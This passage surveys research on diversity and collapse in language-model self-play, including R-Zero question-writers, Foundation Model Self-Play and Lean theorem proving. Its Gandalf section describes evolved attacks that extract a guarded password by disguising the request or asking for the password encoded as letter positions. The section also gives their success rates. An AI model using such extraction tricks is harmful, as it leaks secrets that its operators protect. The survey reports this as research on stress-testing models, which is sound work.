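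Kumar and colleagues also ran versions in which each new program faced only the most recent winners, in one case only the last. The programs still came to beat more human-written opponents in every version, so the growing list of opponents is not the whole explanation. Each round's search started from all the earlier winners, which may have preserved skills that the current opponent didn't test. One style of play may also work against almost anything. Averaged over 1,920 grids, the fittest programs started many threads and used little memory.

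A longer list had a clearer effect on cycling, which the researchers measured by counting rock-paper-scissors groups of three winners. Facing the last ten winners instead of only the last one reduced the number of these groups by 77%. Hillis's sorting networks had faced only the current parasites.

The convergence between runs surprised the researchers, because runs with different starting programs build up different opponents. They suggest that one general behaviour may attract all runs. The same language model wrote the programs in every run, so its tendencies may also have contributed, although the varied code is some evidence against this. *DEI* (2026) extends the algorithm to several language models, which search in parallel and share the winners of their rounds. Using different models adds a new source of variety, but sharing opponents could also give all the searches nearly the same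 objective.

Independent runs can also end up alike without a growing list of opponents. *PopGen* (2026) reports that agents trained to cooperate with copies of themselves often settle on the same few conventions. In one task, agents had to meet at one of four landmarks. Five groups of four policies were trained from different random starts. Only one group covered all four landmarks, and in another all four policies chose the western one.

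But if each policy picked a landmark at random, a group would cover all four only 9% of the time, so one group in five doing so is no fewer than chance predicts. There is also about an 8% chance that in at least one of the five groups, every policy would pick the same landmark. The second task, a cooking game, is better evidence of a shared tendency, because most pairs put onions in the pot but rarely fetched a dish or served the soup.

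### Self-play with and without an archive

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compared ways to run such a contest with different amounts of pressure for diversity. Two sides compete, and a language model writes the programs for both. The four versions are:

- Vanilla: each side has one program, and the language model keeps improving it using the result of the last match.
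- Novelty: each side has an archive, which accepts any program that the language model considers new compared with its nearest neighbours.
- Quality diversity: a new kind of program enters the archive, and one that resembles an existing program replaces it only if it performs better.
- Open loop: the language model sees the previous program and writes another, without seeing any results.

The quality-diversity version works like MAP-Elites, except that nobody has to choose the grid's features. It finds nearest neighbours by comparing text embeddings.

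The first test was a game of tag between a fast pursuer that turns slowly and a slower evader that can turn instantly. Each version produced 250 programs per side. To measure diversity, Dharna and colleagues reduced the embeddings of all the programs to two dimensions, divided that space into 625 cells and counted the cells each version filled. The two versions with archives filled more cells than the other two. The quality-diversity version also had the highest average score across all the cells, with empty cells counted as zero.

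This comparison is partly circular, because the archives select for distance between embeddings and the researchers drew the map using embeddings from the same model. The extra variety also made little difference to the best programs. The vanilla version produced the strongest evader, and the best programs of each version did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suspect the language model already knew good strategies for this kind of game.

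The second test was Gandalf, a puzzle in which an attacker tries to get a language model to reveal a password. Of its seven levels of defence, levels 3 and 4 check the model's answer for the password, levels 5 and 6 check the attacker's question, and level 7 combines all four checks. Here only the attackers evolved. The table shows how often their attacks succeeded, as the median of four runs:

| Version | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
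|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality diversity | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Vanilla | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Open loop | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The quality-diversity version scored significantly higher on the map than the others (*p* < 0.05), but its lead in the table is small. Seeing the results of earlier attacks made a much larger difference than keeping an archive.

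Level 7 shows a limitation of a collection of specialists. Attacks that beat levels 5 and 6 disguise the question but let the model answer plainly. For example, one tells the model that the attacker misheard a word and asks what it could have been. Attacks that beat levels 3 and 4 get a coded answer, such as the password as a list of letter positions, but have to ask for it openly. No attacker both disguised the question and got a coded answer. The language models in this experiment date from 2024, and a newer one might combine the two tricks.

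Digital Red Queen has the opposite strengths. Its later programs do well against many opponents but no longer include a specialist for each. Neither study ran both designs on the same game. The two results don't conflict, because Dharna and colleagues measured variety among the programs of each version, whereas Kumar and colleagues measured it between runs.

### Question-writers that repeat themselves

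In another kind of self-play, one language model writes questions and another answers them. Zong and colleagues count the question-writer as part of the environment because it doesn't compete in the task it sets. The solver is a single agent, so the diversity that matters here is mainly among the questions.

Most of the studies examine R-Zero, a 2025 system for mathematics that Chengsong Huang and colleagues built. The writer and the solver start as copies of the same model and take turns training. The solver answers each new question several times, and *s* is the share of its answers that agree with the most common one. The writer's reward is

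reward = min(s, 1 − s) − (number of similar questions in the batch / size of the batch)

If five of ten answers agree, the first part is 0.5, its maximum. If nine agree, the question is probably too easy and the first part is 0.1. The second part is a form of fitness sharing. The solver then trains on the questions of medium difficulty, treating its own most common answer as correct.

Three studies from 2026 found that the questions deteriorate within a few rounds. They are Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*. All three trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

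| Study | Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues | New questions that repeat an earlier one | 71% | 84% |
| Dineen and colleagues | Average agreement among the solver's answers | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | Training questions in the five largest types | 17% | 69% |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | Questions that are valid | 76.5% | 39.5% |

The change in the second row happened between the first and second rounds, and the changes in the other rows took up to five rounds. Language models judged the repetition, types and validity, so the exact percentages depend on those judges. For the last two rows, they judged samples of 200 questions per round.

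The penalty for repetition did not prevent this because it compares only the wording of questions and only within one batch. Li, Huang and colleagues found that it split the most common type of question into 22 groups. Suppose 88 of 200 questions in a batch are of one type. Each would lose 0.44 points if they were grouped together, but only 0.02 if they were split into 22 groups of four. Li, He and colleagues add that the writer can return to questions from earlier rounds without penalty. Novelty search keeps an archive to discourage such returns.

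The reward also can't distinguish a hard question from a flawed one, since both divide the solver's answers. Selecting questions of medium difficulty therefore lowered the share that were valid. In the fifth round, 39.5% of all questions were valid, but only 27.6% of those R-Zero selected for training were.

The solver also got worse in Li, Huang and colleagues' ten-round experiment. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round and then fell to 34.6. To check whether flawed questions contributed, they trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after a stronger model had repaired those 507. The solver trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, and the other scored 46.5.

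### Remedies and their limits

Li, He and colleagues gave the question writer a memory of all earlier questions and penalised it for writing similar ones. Their system compares questions by turning each into a short program that solves it, so that word problems with the same calculation look alike. The share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%, but the solver improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. R-Zero's best score was 49.1, and the solver reached 49.6 without the memory. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran the same method, its lead over R-Zero was 0.7 points instead of 3.5.

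Dineen and colleagues instead blocked a random 15% or 25% of the writer's vocabulary and changed the blocked words with every batch, so the writer couldn't settle on one template. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 25% blocked, the solver's average score on six benchmarks rose from 39.4 to 43.8, with three runs per method. The smaller model gained one point with 15% blocked and lost nearly two with 25%. The method also lowered scores when the writer was larger than the solver.

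One of their tests measures the effect of the questions separately from the rest of the loop. They took the final questions from each version, kept only those whose answers a stronger model confirmed, and trained a new solver on each set. The solver trained on questions from the version with blocked words scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on R-Zero's questions. This is good evidence that the questions themselves were better, although the test can't separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty.

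Li, Huang and colleagues first taught the solver to reject flawed questions. They then penalised the writer for producing such questions, and gave it no reward for a question if a copy of the original model judged any of eight others in the batch to be of the same type. A question passes this check about 43% of the time if 10% of the batch shares its type, and about 6% of the time if 30% does. The five largest types made up 24% of questions in the fifth round, and the solver scored 51.9 in the tenth.

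Checking validity mattered more for long runs than checking novelty. Without the validity check, scores collapsed late in the run, while without the novelty check they declined slightly but stayed above the starting point. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) similarly concludes that a strict filter on the training questions prevents collapse and that no reward tested did so without it. Too much diversity can also hurt. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, the questions became more varied but the solver did worse. They suggest that the stricter check rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed.

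Repetition can be hard to notice during training. The word-based measure that Dineen and colleagues tracked stayed flat while the questions narrowed. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that rewards can rise steadily while the amount a solver could learn from the questions is unstable. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its possible outputs are, also fell during self-play, though more slowly when the question-writer was frozen.

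### When a computer checks the answers

Reliable checking does not remove the problem. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a solver model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, where a computer checks every proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a writer model proposed an easier related one. The writer's reward was zero if all eight attempts at a proof failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, the reward was higher for harder problems. A third model, the guide, scored each problem for relevance and clarity, and this score multiplied the writer's reward.

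Without the guide, more than 80% of the proposed theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The proposed theorems' conclusions were also nearly ten times as long. The solver had more problems it could learn from without the guide, but it proved fewer of the original theorems. The researchers estimate that it would eventually level off at 65.5%, compared with 67.1% with the guide. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this gap of 1.6 points is only slightly larger.

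Training can also stall through what Hillis's successors called disengagement. With a different training method, the solver's outputs became so uniform that it proved nearly every problem either on every attempt or on none. The writer gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning.

A frozen writer avoids the drift towards strange problems, but Bailey and colleagues found that the solver soon mastered all of the frozen writer's problems. The frozen version did better than training on the original theorems alone, but worse than the version without a guide, even though that version's problems had become long and convoluted. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that questions written during training were more varied, and taught arithmetic better, than 6,400 questions written in advance. The number of questions the model wrote at a time also differed, one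 versus 16, which may explain part of the difference.
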